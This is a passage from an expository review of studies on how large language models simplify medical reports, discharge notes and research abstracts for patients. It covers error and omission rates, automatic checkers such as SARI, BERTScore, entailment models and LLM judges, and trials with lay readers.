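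Other versions made bad news sound better. The mass had almost doubled in size, to 22 mm, but one version described it as a "small, abnormal growth that has gotten bigger". Another added that the brain "does not seem to be damaged". One version of the cancer patient's report made the news sound worse, suggesting that the lymph nodes might have cancer when the source reported no evidence of new cancer in them.

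### When the model revises its own text

Yang, Cherian and Vucetic (2024), in *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification*, had ChatGPT-3.5 check and revise its own simplifications of 40 sentences from real reports. One copy of the model wrote a simple version. Two more copies, told to act as a radiologist and a patient, commented on it. A fourth condensed their comments for the first copy, which then rewrote the text. The cycle continued until the fourth copy found nothing important left to fix.

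The researchers used two starting prompts, a plain one and one that made the model reason in steps. A human radiologist scored the versions produced with and without the revision cycle on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Score | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with revision | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.73 | 4.65 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
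| Completeness | 4.90 | 4.68 | 4.78 | 4.88 |
| Freedom from invented content | 4.93 | 4.90 | 4.85 | 4.83 |
| Simplicity | 3.10 | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.58 |

Revision made the text simpler with both prompts, but it lowered correctness with one and raised it with the other. These differences are tiny. The drop from 4.73 to 4.65 amounts to three points across 40 sentences, which one badly marked sentence could explain.

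The radiologist found eight factual errors in the 80 revised versions. One source sentence described a few spots on a scan as "too small to characterize, probably simple cysts". The revised version said there were "tiny fluid-filled sacs, called cysts". Because it left out "probably", a patient reading it would not know that nobody had established what the spots were.

Yang and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes invented information while trying to respond to the comments. Two of their examples fit that explanation, because in each the model answered a question that a patient might ask but the source does not address. It added that a patient's shrunken kidneys were "not functioning well", which a CT scan cannot establish. It also changed "status post hysterectomy", which means only that the patient had her uterus removed at some time in the past, to say that she was "in the recovery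 phase". Another of the eight errors is debatable, because the radiologist rejected "clusters of immune cells" as a description of granulomas, which do form from immune cells.

Eight computer science students nevertheless voted the revised step-by-step version the best, or joint best, for 27 of the 40 sentences, and their comments show that they valued being told how serious a finding was. Radiologists often leave that judgement to the doctor who ordered the scan, so a model that supplies it has to infer it. In one popular version, the model called a slipped vertebra "mild" where the source had only "grade 1". That inference was sound, but inferring severity also led to the error about the kidneys.

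### Pooled results for scan reports

The meta-analysis *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 38 studies, with 12,922 simplified reports and 121 clinician reviewers. On scales from 1 to 5, clinicians rated the reports an average of 4.45 for accuracy (27 studies) and 4.53 for completeness (14 studies). Accuracy averaged 4.77 in studies of GPT-4 and 4.09 in studies of the older GPT-3.5. Those studies used different reports and reviewers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the newer model was better.

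In the thirteen studies with usable counts of errors of any kind, reviewers found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports (4.5%). The pooled rate is higher, at 7.2%, because the statistical method gives small studies more weight than their share of the reports. For clinically significant errors, which could change the apparent diagnosis or its severity, the pooled rate is 0.9% (38 of 4,037 reports), but this estimate is based on only two studies.

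Clinicians were more cautious when researchers asked about releasing the reports. Their average rating was 3.93 for readiness to send to patients and 3.79 for the statement that there was no potential for harm. Alabed and colleagues attribute this caution to concerns about errors, oversimplification and the anxiety of patients who read a result without context. Even an accurate report can still cause this anxiety. In one of their examples, a patient learns of a fetal death from a report before a clinician can explain it with compassion.

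These lower ratings come from small samples. Clinicians rated readiness for release in three studies with 165 reports, and harm in six studies with 122 reports. Many of the clinicians who rated accuracy rated neither of these, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the studies. The plausible range for readiness is 3.10 to 4.77, which includes the average for accuracy.

The pooled averages also combine very different studies. One study of MRI reports supplied almost half of the simplified texts, while most of the others were small, single-hospital studies. Half of the studies that used medical reviewers had three or fewer. None of the studies examined simplified reports in routine use, where a busy doctor might have to approve each one and could miss errors a researcher would catch.

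Later studies still show a need for checking. *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (Healthcare in Europe, November 2026) describes a study from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, published in *Scientific Reports*. Accessibility experts wrote three plain versions of each of 50 medical reports based on clinical cases. The researchers used these texts to train and test small models from four families, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. All four families left out important clinical details, invented or altered data, and produced fragmented or disjointed text. Clumsy prose had become rare in the PLABA competition, but small models can apparently still produce it. The researchers consider human oversight essential.

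A study of brain and spine scan reports, published in the same journal in May 2026, had more encouraging results. Two neuroradiologists independently checked the simplified reports for omissions, invented information and imprecise wording. MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* reports that clinically relevant errors were rare. The researchers also stress that clinicians need to oversee such tools.

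### Discharge notes and the cost of shortening

Discharge notes can include the reason for admission, the treatment in hospital, the drugs to take at home and the next appointment. Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 50 real notes from a New York hospital group for *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*. Physicians on the team spent six weeks refining a prompt for GPT-4. The model then shortened the notes from an average of 1,520 words to 338 and wrote them at about a sixth-grade reading level.

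Twenty-five junior doctors compared the new versions with the originals, with two doctors assigned to each note. They gave the top rating for accuracy in 54 of the 100 reviews, judged the text entirely complete in 56 and raised a safety concern in 18. Because both doctors may have raised concerns about the same note, those 18 reviews cover between 9 and 18 of the 50 notes (18% to 36%).

Omissions were the most common problem. Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 described an omission and only four described invented content. One invented detail was that the patient came to hospital because of chest pain, which the account of the hospital stay never mentioned. Another misleading passage fitted neither category. Its statement that the staff "gave water pills for heart problems" suggests a new episode of heart failure, when the patient was only resuming the drugs she took at home.

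Zaretsky and colleagues think that many omissions resulted from their own instructions, which favoured short sentences and a one-page format. They worry less about omissions than about invented information, because patients can still find what was left out in the original. But the original is of little help to a patient who could not understand it, and she cannot tell from the plain version that a procedure is missing. Of the 43 reviews that noted a procedure, 17 found the description incomplete.

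*Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025), a German study, tested whether entering a note in sections would reduce omissions. The researchers gave GPT-4o 20 real cardiology notes from nine hospitals, entering each note both all at once and in four sections within the same chat. The sections covered diagnoses, the course of treatment, drugs and recommendations. The researchers expected the model to process each section more thoroughly and to use its earlier answers as examples. Twelve doctors produced 120 ratings, 60 for each method. The table gives the share of ratings that agreed or strongly agreed with each description.

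| Description | Whole note at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible for patients | 88% | 97% |
| Median length (original: 287 words) | 382 words | 866 words |

Simplifying notes section by section seemed to make the text more complete, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Drug doses were missing only when the model received the whole note at once, and Rust and colleagues consider these omissions perhaps the most critical problem. But the section-by-section versions were no more correct than the whole-note versions, and they were about three times as long as the original notes.

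One doctor wrote that "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". A patient who read the wrong version might believe that her treatment had failed or that she was in immediate danger. Rust and colleagues think that the model confused past and present because they had removed the dates of diagnoses to protect privacy. If so, the error should be less common in notes that keep their dates. Other comments were about true statements that could alarm patients needlessly. For example, the model described a patent foramen ovale, a usually harmless opening between the heart's upper chambers, as a small hole in the heart.

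In *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting as another way to direct the model's attention. They used a program to highlight detailed medical phrases in 15 discharge notes for heart patients, then asked GPT-4o for a short structured summary of each note that focused on the highlighted text. These summaries contained 96% of the important information, compared with 88% for summaries of unhighlighted notes. They had two factual errors instead of three, a difference too small to show that highlighting improves correctness.

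In one of the three errors in the summaries of unmarked notes, "or" became "and". In the source, a finding was consistent with either pneumonia or fluid in the lung tissue. The summary presented these competing explanations as simultaneous problems, much as "DD" became a diagnosis. The study is only a first step towards text for patients, because the researchers planned to simplify the summaries afterwards. The reviewer was one of the researchers, a doctoral student in computer science rather than a clinician.

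Some systems go further and write new instructions for the patient, which gives the model more room to add advice. In *The quality and safety of using generative AI to produce patient-centred discharge instructions*, Stanceski and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 notes from a research database and found that 18% of the outputs had potentially harmful problems that came from the tool. Six percent contained invented information and 3% introduced new medications. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* treats the 18% as a result for earlier models and reports that newer ones have reduced the risk. However, in *What's Going On With Me*, Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's patient letters were readable but still left out some information relevant to safety.

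### How high ratings can hide serious errors

In the Munich study, the radiologists' overall ratings were much more favorable than their detailed comments. In at least 34 of the 45 ratings, the radiologist agreed or strongly agreed that the simplified report was factually correct. The same radiologists had marked incorrect passages in 23 versions. For at least 12 versions, therefore, the same radiologist must have both marked an incorrect passage and agreed that the report was factually correct.

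A reviewer can reasonably call a report correct on the whole if one sentence in it is wrong, but that sentence may be the one that names the diagnosis. Averages hide such errors even more. If 99 reports score 5 for accuracy and one with a dangerous error scores 1, the average is 4.96, well above the 4.45 in the meta-analysis.

Counts of harmful errors are more informative, but researchers have counted different things.

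| Study | Material | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeblick and colleagues | 45 versions of three invented scan reports | Versions from which a patient might draw a harmful conclusion | 36% |
| Alabed and colleagues | 4,037 scan reports from two studies | Reports with a clinically significant error | 0.9% |
| Zaretsky and colleagues | 50 real discharge notes | Reviews that raised a safety concern | 18% |
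| Rust and colleagues | 20 real discharge notes | Ratings that did not agree that the text was harmless | 17% for whole notes, 12% by section |
| Stanceski and colleagues | 100 discharge notes from a database | Outputs with a potentially harmful problem caused by the tool | 18% |

Models improved between 2022 and 2025, but the fall from 36% to 0.9% doesn't measure by how much, because Jeblick and colleagues asked radiologists to list every harmful conclusion they could imagine, including ones that would only cause distress. The two figures of 18% aren't equivalent either, since one is a share of reviews and the other a share of texts.

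Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In the New York study, the two doctors assigned to a note agreed only 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top rating for accuracy. Reviewers who gave that rating at random to 54% of notes would have agreed about half the time. The 54% figure may still be a fair average of the doctors' opinions, but their ratings cannot be used to identify which notes were safe to send. The doctors agreed 88% of the time on whether specific items were present, so a checklist may be more reliable than a general judgement.

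Rare errors are hard to study in small samples. If 0.9% of reports contain a clinically significant error, a study of 50 reports has a 64% chance of including none. Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues calculated that they would need about 78,000 items of information to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between their two sets of summaries. They had 1,665, and comparing 78,000 by hand would be impractical.

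The choice of material matters too. The Munich team and *Open Weight LLMs in Radiology Reporting* both used invented reports, while *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* used five selected documents, only one of them a discharge summary. Rust and colleagues warn that invented cases lack the rare abbreviations and unfinished sentences of real notes, which would make them too easy. But their sample was not fully representative either, because they excluded rare diseases and removed test results to protect privacy. Yang and colleagues chose only sentences that made sense on their own, which ruled out errors caused by confusing one finding with another.

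Invented reports can also be harder than average. Each of the three Munich reports had several connected findings, whereas many real scans show little or nothing wrong. The random sample of New York notes avoids both problems, but it covers only one month in one hospital group.

### Why the rates differ from those for research abstracts

In Joseph and colleagues' study of trial abstracts, 31.3% of GPT-4's summaries contained an incorrect addition, more than four times the pooled rate of 7.2% for errors of any kind in simplified scan reports. Part of the gap arises because the medical students in that study checked every addition, while many of the clinicians who reviewed scan reports gave only a general rating. The clinicians who did count errors defined them differently.

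The change in length also varies. GPT-4 cut the trial abstracts by more than half, whereas Alabed and colleagues report that simplified scan reports are often longer than the originals because the model adds definitions and explanations. In the discharge studies, omissions were the main complaint when GPT-4 cut notes to less than a quarter of their length, but doctors rated most of the results complete when GPT-4o expanded the notes section by section.

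Scan reports also contain fewer of the claims that models tend to distort. A scan report mostly lists observations about one patient, so there is no comparison group for a model to omit and no wider population for it to extend the findings to. Belem and colleagues likewise found fewer changes in certainty per sentence in whole X-ray reports than in abstracts.

But patient records present difficulties that abstracts mostly do not. Clinicians write them for colleagues who know the abbreviations and the patient's history, so the meaning of a phrase may depend on information outside the text. A model can therefore easily turn an old operation into a recent one, a treated blockage into a current one, or a suspected tumour into a confirmed one. Such an error may count as only one wrong word in a long report, but it can change the patient's understanding of her whole condition.

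## Tests of automatic checks for changed meaning

Comparing summaries with their sources by hand is so slow that no hospital could have a panel of experts check every report it simplifies, so researchers have tried to build software that finds the same errors. They test a checker by running it on texts that people have already rated and measuring how closely its scores follow the ratings.

### Counting shared words

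ROUGE compares an output with a reference summary, and its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Suppose the reference is "Abnormal flow may indicate poor outcomes" and a model writes "Abnormal flow may not indicate poor outcomes". The two share six words. *A Comprehensive Survey on Process-Oriented Automatic Text Summarization* (2024) describes how such a count becomes a score. Precision is the share of the output's words that match the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that match the output, and the F-score combines the two:

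precision = 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86

recall = 6 ÷ 6 = 1

F = 2 × 0.86 × 1 ÷ (0.86 + 1) = 0.92

The extra word turns a warning into a reassurance, but the output still scores 0.92 out of 1. A reasonable plain-language version, "Unusual blood flow can be a sign of problems", shares only the word "flow" with the reference and scores 0.13.

SARI, the most popular score for text simplification, also uses the source. It compares the words the output added, kept and deleted with those that human writers added, kept and deleted in the same source, then averages the three results. This rewards a model for dropping jargon that people also dropped, but the score still only counts words.

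Devaraj and colleagues (2022) found only weak correlations between SARI and the errors their raters marked. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.27, and their sign varied by model. On Wikipedia sentences, the model Access had the best SARI score (49.7) even though it substituted information most often. T5 substituted information least often but tied for the worst score (34.9).

The PLABA competition had a similar result. Science writers rated a GPT-3.5 system best in 2023, but it came 13th of 16 on SARI, even though Ondov and colleagues had four human-written versions of every abstract to compare its output with. Of all the scores they tried, SARI and SAMSA, the two designed for simplification, agreed least with the human ratings. In 2024 they stopped writing reference versions and spent the money on more human judging.

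Developers still use these scores. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) rates medical summaries by averaging 11 equally weighted measures, only three of which test agreement with the source. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system that writes five versions of each Cochrane sentence and picks one with a formula modelled partly on SARI. The formula rewards a moderate length, words kept from the source, short words and 40 words common in Cochrane's summaries. Those 40 words include both "reduced" and "uncertain", so a version can earn the same credit for using either.

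### Similarity and entailment

BERTScore compares words by similarity of meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours, so "baby" and "infant" get similar vectors. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the closest word in the other and averages the similarities, so paraphrases count toward the score. But words with opposite meanings, such as "increases" and "reduces", also appear in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close.

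An entailment checker is a model that estimates whether the source supports a sentence in the summary, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the source says "we do not know whether the class reduces falls", that leaves open the claim that the class does not help, and a good checker should flag the claim. SummaC compares the texts sentence by sentence and combines the results. AlignScore matches each claim with the passage that supports it best. DAE splits a sentence into links between pairs of words and tests each link. FactCC, a related program, was trained on artificial examples to detect inconsistent text.

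Devaraj and colleagues compared several of these measures with their raters' labels. The first three measures in the table score similarity, and a high score should mean few errors, so their best possible correlation with the labels is −1. FactCC and DAE estimate the probability of an error, so their best possible correlation is 1.

| Measure | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
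| Share of words in common | −0.39 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| BERTScore | −0.40 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
| Similarity of whole-sentence vectors | −0.38 | −0.72 | −0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DAE | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

BERTScore tracks deletions well because the deleted words have no match in the simplified text. Counting shared words works nearly as well, so BERTScore's word vectors add little here. Substitutions barely affect the similarity scores, since changing "100 cats" to "200 cats" leaves almost every word in place. DAE does best on substitutions, but its correlation with human ratings is still weak. The raters agreed poorly on substitutions, which limits how well any checker could score. The test sentences came from Wikipedia and news articles, so the figures for medical text could differ.

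Devaraj and colleagues then trained their own classifier on 1,004 labelled examples, adding 10,000 artificial errors for insertions and substitutions. For changes that destroyed the main idea, its F1 score (the combination of precision and recall used above, out of 100) was 52.1 on deletions, 30.4 on insertions and 9.5 on substitutions. The labelled examples included only 33 such substitutions, so the classifier had few real ones to learn from.

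Vector similarity also works poorly on summaries that are much shorter than their sources. *Focus On Facts* (2026) compared 1,600 news summaries with the original articles and found that the similarity of their vectors had a correlation of only 0.21 with experts' ratings of consistency. The correlation was just 0.02 for a version of the model with extra training to be sensitive to facts, probably because it gave accurate summaries lower scores for leaving things out.

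Entailment avoids that problem, because a short summary can follow from a long source. But a summary that omits a side effect can still pass if every sentence it contains follows from the source. Medical text adds other difficulties. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) cites research showing that entailment models perform worse when the type of text changes, and that quirks in the clinical data used to test them can inflate their scores.

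### Questions, answers and judges

A question-answering checker picks a key phrase from the summary, such as "poor outcomes", and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "What may abnormal flow indicate?" A second model answers the question using only the source. The program compares this answer with the phrase from the summary, and a mismatch lowers the score. Because the questions are about key phrases, the checker may never test whether the source used the word "may".

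An LLM can also judge summaries. Researchers give it the source, the summary and rating instructions, and ask for a score and a reason. The instructions can specify what to look for, such as certainty in the work of Belem and colleagues.

Joseph and colleagues tested both approaches, along with entailment checkers, on the 345 summaries of trial abstracts that medical students had rated. They used Kendall's correlation, which measures how consistently a checker and the students put pairs of summaries in the same order. It is 1 if the order always matches, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is always reversed. The last column of the table gives correlations with the students' average rating of each summary.

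| Checker | Population | Comparator | Results | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.265 | 0.341 | 0.405 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4 after extracting the parts | 0.270 | 0.387 | 0.372 | 0.474 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 0.226 | 0.177 | 0.221 | 0.290 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 0.237 | 0.176 | 0.248 | 0.289 |
| AlignScore | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.242 | 0.244 |
| DAE | 0.116 | 0.123 | 0.075 | 0.152 |
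| Llama-2 as judge | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.055 |

GPT-4 was the best judge, but it put only 68% of pairs in the same order as the students, counting ties. QAFactEval matched the students on 61%. Alpaca, Mistral and the small version of Llama-2 were almost useless as judges.

In the second row of the table, GPT-4 first extracted the population, intervention, comparator, outcome and results from both texts and then compared them. This helped most with the comparator, which models often omit. A judge that must first write down what the treatment was compared with is perhaps more likely to notice when the summary leaves it out.

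### Good on average, unreliable for one summary

The checkers did much better at ranking the three models that wrote the summaries. As a judge, GPT-4 gave average ratings of 3.61 to Alpaca, 3.53 to itself and 3.15 to Llama-2, the same order as the students' ratings. QAFactEval, QuestEval and AlignScore also got the order right, while DAE put Llama-2 ahead of GPT-4. Ranking three models is a weak test, since a random order would be right one time in six. Still, averages over 115 summaries should be more reliable than single scores, because scores that are too low and scores that are too high can cancel out.

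The checkers were weak at judging individual summaries. A developer can use averages to choose between two models, but an app that hides or flags doubtful text has to judge each summary separately. A checker that is right on average may still pass a summary that leaves out the patient's disease.

Even the correlations for single summaries may overstate how well the checkers work. The students preferred Alpaca's summaries, which were mostly copied from the abstracts, so a program that only recognised copied text would agree with the students fairly often. QAFactEval gave Alpaca's summaries an average of 3.68 on its five-point scale and GPT-4's 1.98, a far larger gap than the students saw. The correlations could be lower for summaries by a single model that rewrites freely.

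Joseph and colleagues also found problems in a small sample of the reasons the judge models gave for their scores. Mistral often assessed the abstract instead of the summary. Llama-2 wrote long explanations that ended in the wrong conclusion, and the researchers had to reverse its rating scale because it could not follow the original instructions. GPT-4's reasons mostly made sense, but some did not mention critical errors, and without the extraction step it often gave high scores to inaccurate summaries. A busy reviewer who sees a high score with a fluent explanation could easily believe that someone had checked the text.

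### Explanations that are not in the source

All these checkers have trouble with added explanation, which a good plain-language summary needs. If a summary explains what a bronchodilator is and the abstract does not, an entailment checker finds no support for the sentence, and a question-answering checker finds no answer.

For *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences label the 2,740 sentences in 200 human-written summaries, most of them from Cochrane. The annotators classed 44% as explanations, and about two thirds of those had no matching sentence in the abstract. The category is not clear-cut, since the annotators' agreement on what counted as an explanation was only 0.43.

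An earlier test set, APPLS (2024), introduces errors into human-written summaries by fixed rules. Because the errors are known, the test can show whether a checker's score falls when they are added. One rule replaces a medical term, such as the name of a virus, with a related term that contradicts the original but still reads smoothly. According to You and Guo, APPLS showed that existing checkers could verify content from the source but not added information, and that LLM judges had only limited sensitivity to such errors. They also object that rule-based changes can produce implausible text, whereas real errors are often plausible.

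Their own checker, PlainQAFact, treats the two kinds of sentence separately:

1. A classifier labels each sentence of the summary as a simplification of the source or an explanation.
2. For a simplification, the program looks for answers to its questions only in the abstract.
3. For an explanation, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
4. It averages the scores for each group and weights the two averages by the number of sentences.

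Using all the sources instead of only the abstract raised PlainQAFact's score on explanations alone from 72.7% to 81.0%. The score is how often a checker rates a true summary higher than a false one, and random guessing would score 50%.

For the main test, You and Guo had GPT-4o rewrite every sentence of the 200 human summaries to make it false. They also tested the checkers on FareBio, a set of summaries that seven LLMs wrote about 25 scientific articles.

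| Checker | Human summaries and false copies | Summaries by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2% | 75.7% |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4% | 66.1% |
| QAFactEval | 96.4% | 81.6% |
| AlignScore | 92.5% | 81.0% |
| SummaC | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| QuestEval | 70.1% | 86.4% |

The order almost reverses between the two columns. You and Guo blame FareBio's labels, which count any sentence traceable to the source as correct, even if it distorts what the source said. FareBio also has only 33 false summaries, so the plausible range for PlainQAFact runs from 49% to 82%. The first column has a weakness too, because GPT-4o may leave recognisable traces in the false sentences it writes. You and Guo acknowledge this and found that PlainQAFact still beat the other automatic measures when they used the word swaps from APPLS instead.

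Both tests are also easier than real use. The false copies are false in every sentence, and FareBio's false summaries consist entirely of sentences labelled false. A patient's summary is more likely to have one wrong sentence among ten correct ones. PlainQAFact averages over sentences, so that one error would have little effect on the score.

In one printed example of PlainQAFact failing, the summary correctly described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square. The program generated a question about what kind of square it was, retrieved a passage on skin grafts and answered with a gauze dressing, so the true sentence got a low score. In another, a model had cut off a range of numbers so that it ended in "0". The program generated a question only about the word "physicians" in that sentence, got a matching answer and missed the error. You and Guo warn that PlainQAFact often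 overlooks numbers, which would make it unreliable for catching a wrong dose.

### The checkers of 2026

Newer checkers use more training data or better models. In the 2026 SimpleText competition, teams had to find faulty sentences in machine-simplified Cochrane text. Condrey trained an entailment model on 350,000 labelled pairs of a source and a sentence, and scored 0.81 out of 1 on F1, averaged over faulty and sound sentences. The best team, AIIR Lab, scored 0.82. These scores are far higher than that of Devaraj and colleagues' classifier, but the tasks differ. The faults in the competition include leaked instructions, repeated text and garbled output, which are much easier to spot than a missing "probably".

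Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took a different approach and asked how many errors a checker would miss. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The program flags the sentence for a human reader if the average is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use documents whose errors are already labelled and choose the lowest one that satisfies this rule:

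(documents with a missed error + 1) ÷ (all documents + 1) ≤ target

With 350 documents and a target of 15%, the rule allows up to 51 documents with a missed error, since (51 + 1) ÷ (350 + 1) is 14.8%. If new documents resemble the labelled ones, the expected risk of a missed error stays within the target.

Across five kinds of medical summary, the program flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. On 46 documents labelled by clinicians, it caught 88%. It missed at least one unsupported sentence in 6% to 13% of documents. Given these rates and how common errors were, probably only about 20% to 50% of flagged sentences were unsupported.

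Omissions were harder to handle. The program has to identify source sentences that are both important and missing from the summary. It found about 90% of the omissions, but for hospital records and research articles it highlighted 62% to 72% of the source, leaving the reviewer to reread most of it. For X-ray reports, it highlighted 26%. These summaries were for professionals, so the program would need new labelled examples, and perhaps different instructions about explanations, before anyone used it on text for patients.

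GPT-5 mini needed fewer flags to catch changes in meaning than the entailment models that Bedi and colleagues tried. But *VerifAI* (2026) reported that specialised entailment models clearly beat GPT-4 at checking answers to biomedical questions against their cited sources. The results may differ because GPT-4 is a much older model than GPT-5 mini.

LLM judges can treat two medical terms as different when they mean nearly the same thing. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini agreed with doctors about as well as experts do, but it sometimes made this mistake. For example, it rejected a claim about antibiotics for acute rhinosinusitis because the source named closely related conditions instead. Plain-language summaries replace terms in almost every sentence, so this mistake could cause many false alarms.

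Researchers worry more about judges being too lenient. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges can give high scores to fluent writing that contains factual errors, and can mistake an assertive tone for professional credibility. A summary that has lost its hedges is both fluent and assertive, so a judge may overrate it. The review also warns that a GPT model judging another GPT model's text may miss the same kinds of errors that the other model makes. Joseph and colleagues saw no sign that judges favoured their own summaries, but a judge without that bias can still miss errors it would have made itself.

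Some disagreements between LLM judges and human annotators may come from the annotators' mistakes. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts reviewed cases in which an LLM judge and the original annotators disagreed, and confirmed errors that the annotators had missed. A low correlation with human labels therefore does not always mean that a checker is bad. Because annotators miss errors, some published error rates are also probably too low.

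### Checking while writing

A checker that runs after the summary is finished can only assess what the model wrote. Some systems decide in advance which facts the summary must contain, then check for them as they go. Kou (2026), in *ATLAS (Atomic fact To LAy Summary)*, a master's thesis, describes one for research articles:

1. A model splits the full article into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim.
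2. The system compares these facts with the article's abstract and keeps a core set that the abstract supports.
3. For each core fact, it writes a multiple-choice question with one true answer, three false ones and "none of the above". A model answers from the summary, and the system rewrites only the passages that give a wrong answer or none.

The third step reveals omissions, because a question about a missing comparator can't be answered from the summary. Whether it also detects overstated certainty depends on the false answers. For the invented claim about balance classes, the options might be that the class probably reduces falls slightly, increases them, has no effect or reduces fractures. A summary that dropped "probably" would still lead to the right choice. To detect that change, the question would need an option that differs from the correct answer only in certainty.

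Kou tested the system with three LLMs on 284 articles. Compared with asking the same models directly for a summary, it raised AlignScore from 0.38–0.50 to 0.83–0.92 and SummaC from 0.49–0.56 to 0.81–0.93. The summaries still covered most of the facts in the experts' versions. Kou then removed parts of the system in turn and found that the second step accounted for most of the gain in factuality.

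These are large gains, but they don't measure how many false claims remain. An AlignScore of 0.92 does not mean that 92% of the sentences are true. In Joseph and colleagues' test, AlignScore correlated only weakly with the medical students' ratings and was highest for Alpaca's copied text, so part of the improvement may come from wording closer to the source. An LLM judge also preferred the system's summaries, but its judgment is open to the same doubts as that of other LLM judges. The filtering step would probably remove any mention of a harm that is reported in the article but not in the abstract, and it would keep any spin in the abstract.

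Other systems apply the same idea to patient records. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) splits a model's summary into single statements and compares each with the patient's record. Experts judged 97 of 104 summaries clinically consistent. *AgenticSum* (2026) detects unsupported passages in clinical summaries and revises them. Its instructions require the model to accept only what the source explicitly supports and to ignore its own medical knowledge. In a summary for patients, strict use of that rule would remove added explanations, such as the definition of a bronchodilator, along with invented findings.

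All of these systems depend on how they divide the text. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* notes that fact-by-fact checking works only as well as the splitting, which is inconsistent for clinical text. If a program splits "a weekly balance class probably reduces falls slightly" into "the class is weekly" and "the class reduces falls", it loses "probably" and "slightly" before the check begins. A summary that overstates the benefit will then match the program's list of facts.

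## Trials with lay readers

Experts and software can show that a summary differs from its source, but not what a reader believes or does after reading it, so researchers have given model-written summaries to people without medical training. They compared these summaries with human-written ones or with the professional originals.

### Similar ratings, worse answers

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, randomly chose 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written summaries. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. One prompt had no special aim, four each targeted a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and the last targeted all four.

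The researchers recruited 150 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded anyone with medical training. Readers did not know who had written each summary. They answered three multiple-choice questions about the motivation, methods and results of the study it described, and rated how simple and coherent the text was. The summary then disappeared, and readers wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared the summary with the abstract and rated the summary's faithfulness, informativeness and background information.

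The ratings showed almost no difference between GPT-4 and the human writers. The one significant gap was a lower rating for background information in the summaries meant to be informative. All six GPT-4 versions scored as easier than the human ones on readability formulas, but readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human-written summary. They remembered about as much either way, although the paper's discussion section reports better recall for the human versions too.

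The human summaries may have worked better because they were shorter, but Guo and colleagues do not know the reason. Asking GPT-4 for simple summaries did not help, since those summaries were rated the least simple of all.

The questions may have favoured the human writers. Llama-3 wrote them and the researchers reviewed them, but the paper does not state which text Llama-3 worked from. If it used the human summary, GPT-4's versions could lose points for omitting details that only the human writer chose to include.

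Some participants may also have answered carelessly. The sample excluded medically trained people, yet some participants called themselves experts on a topic, and they did worst. Guo and colleagues suggest that they were overconfident, but random clicking would produce the same pattern. Three quarters of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so many patients would probably find the summaries harder than the participants did.

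### ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane's authors

Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) reported a more favourable result in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*. They ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin, in this case 1 point on a 10-point scale. ChatGPT-4o summarised the abstracts of 18 recent Cochrane reviews, and 13 assessors rated its summaries and the published ones without knowing which were which.

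ChatGPT-4o's summaries received median ratings of 9 for information, 9 for level of detail and 10 for readability, while the human-written summaries received 8 for all three. Assessors considered 64% of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to submit with a review, but only 36% of the human ones. They correctly identified ChatGPT's text only 20% of the time.

This trial did not test understanding, since nobody answered questions about the summaries. The quality checklist covered Cochrane's guidance on content and style but had no item on whether a summary agreed with the review. The eleven lay assessors came from the researchers' personal networks and social media. The other two assessors were co-authors of the paper and supplied half of the ratings.

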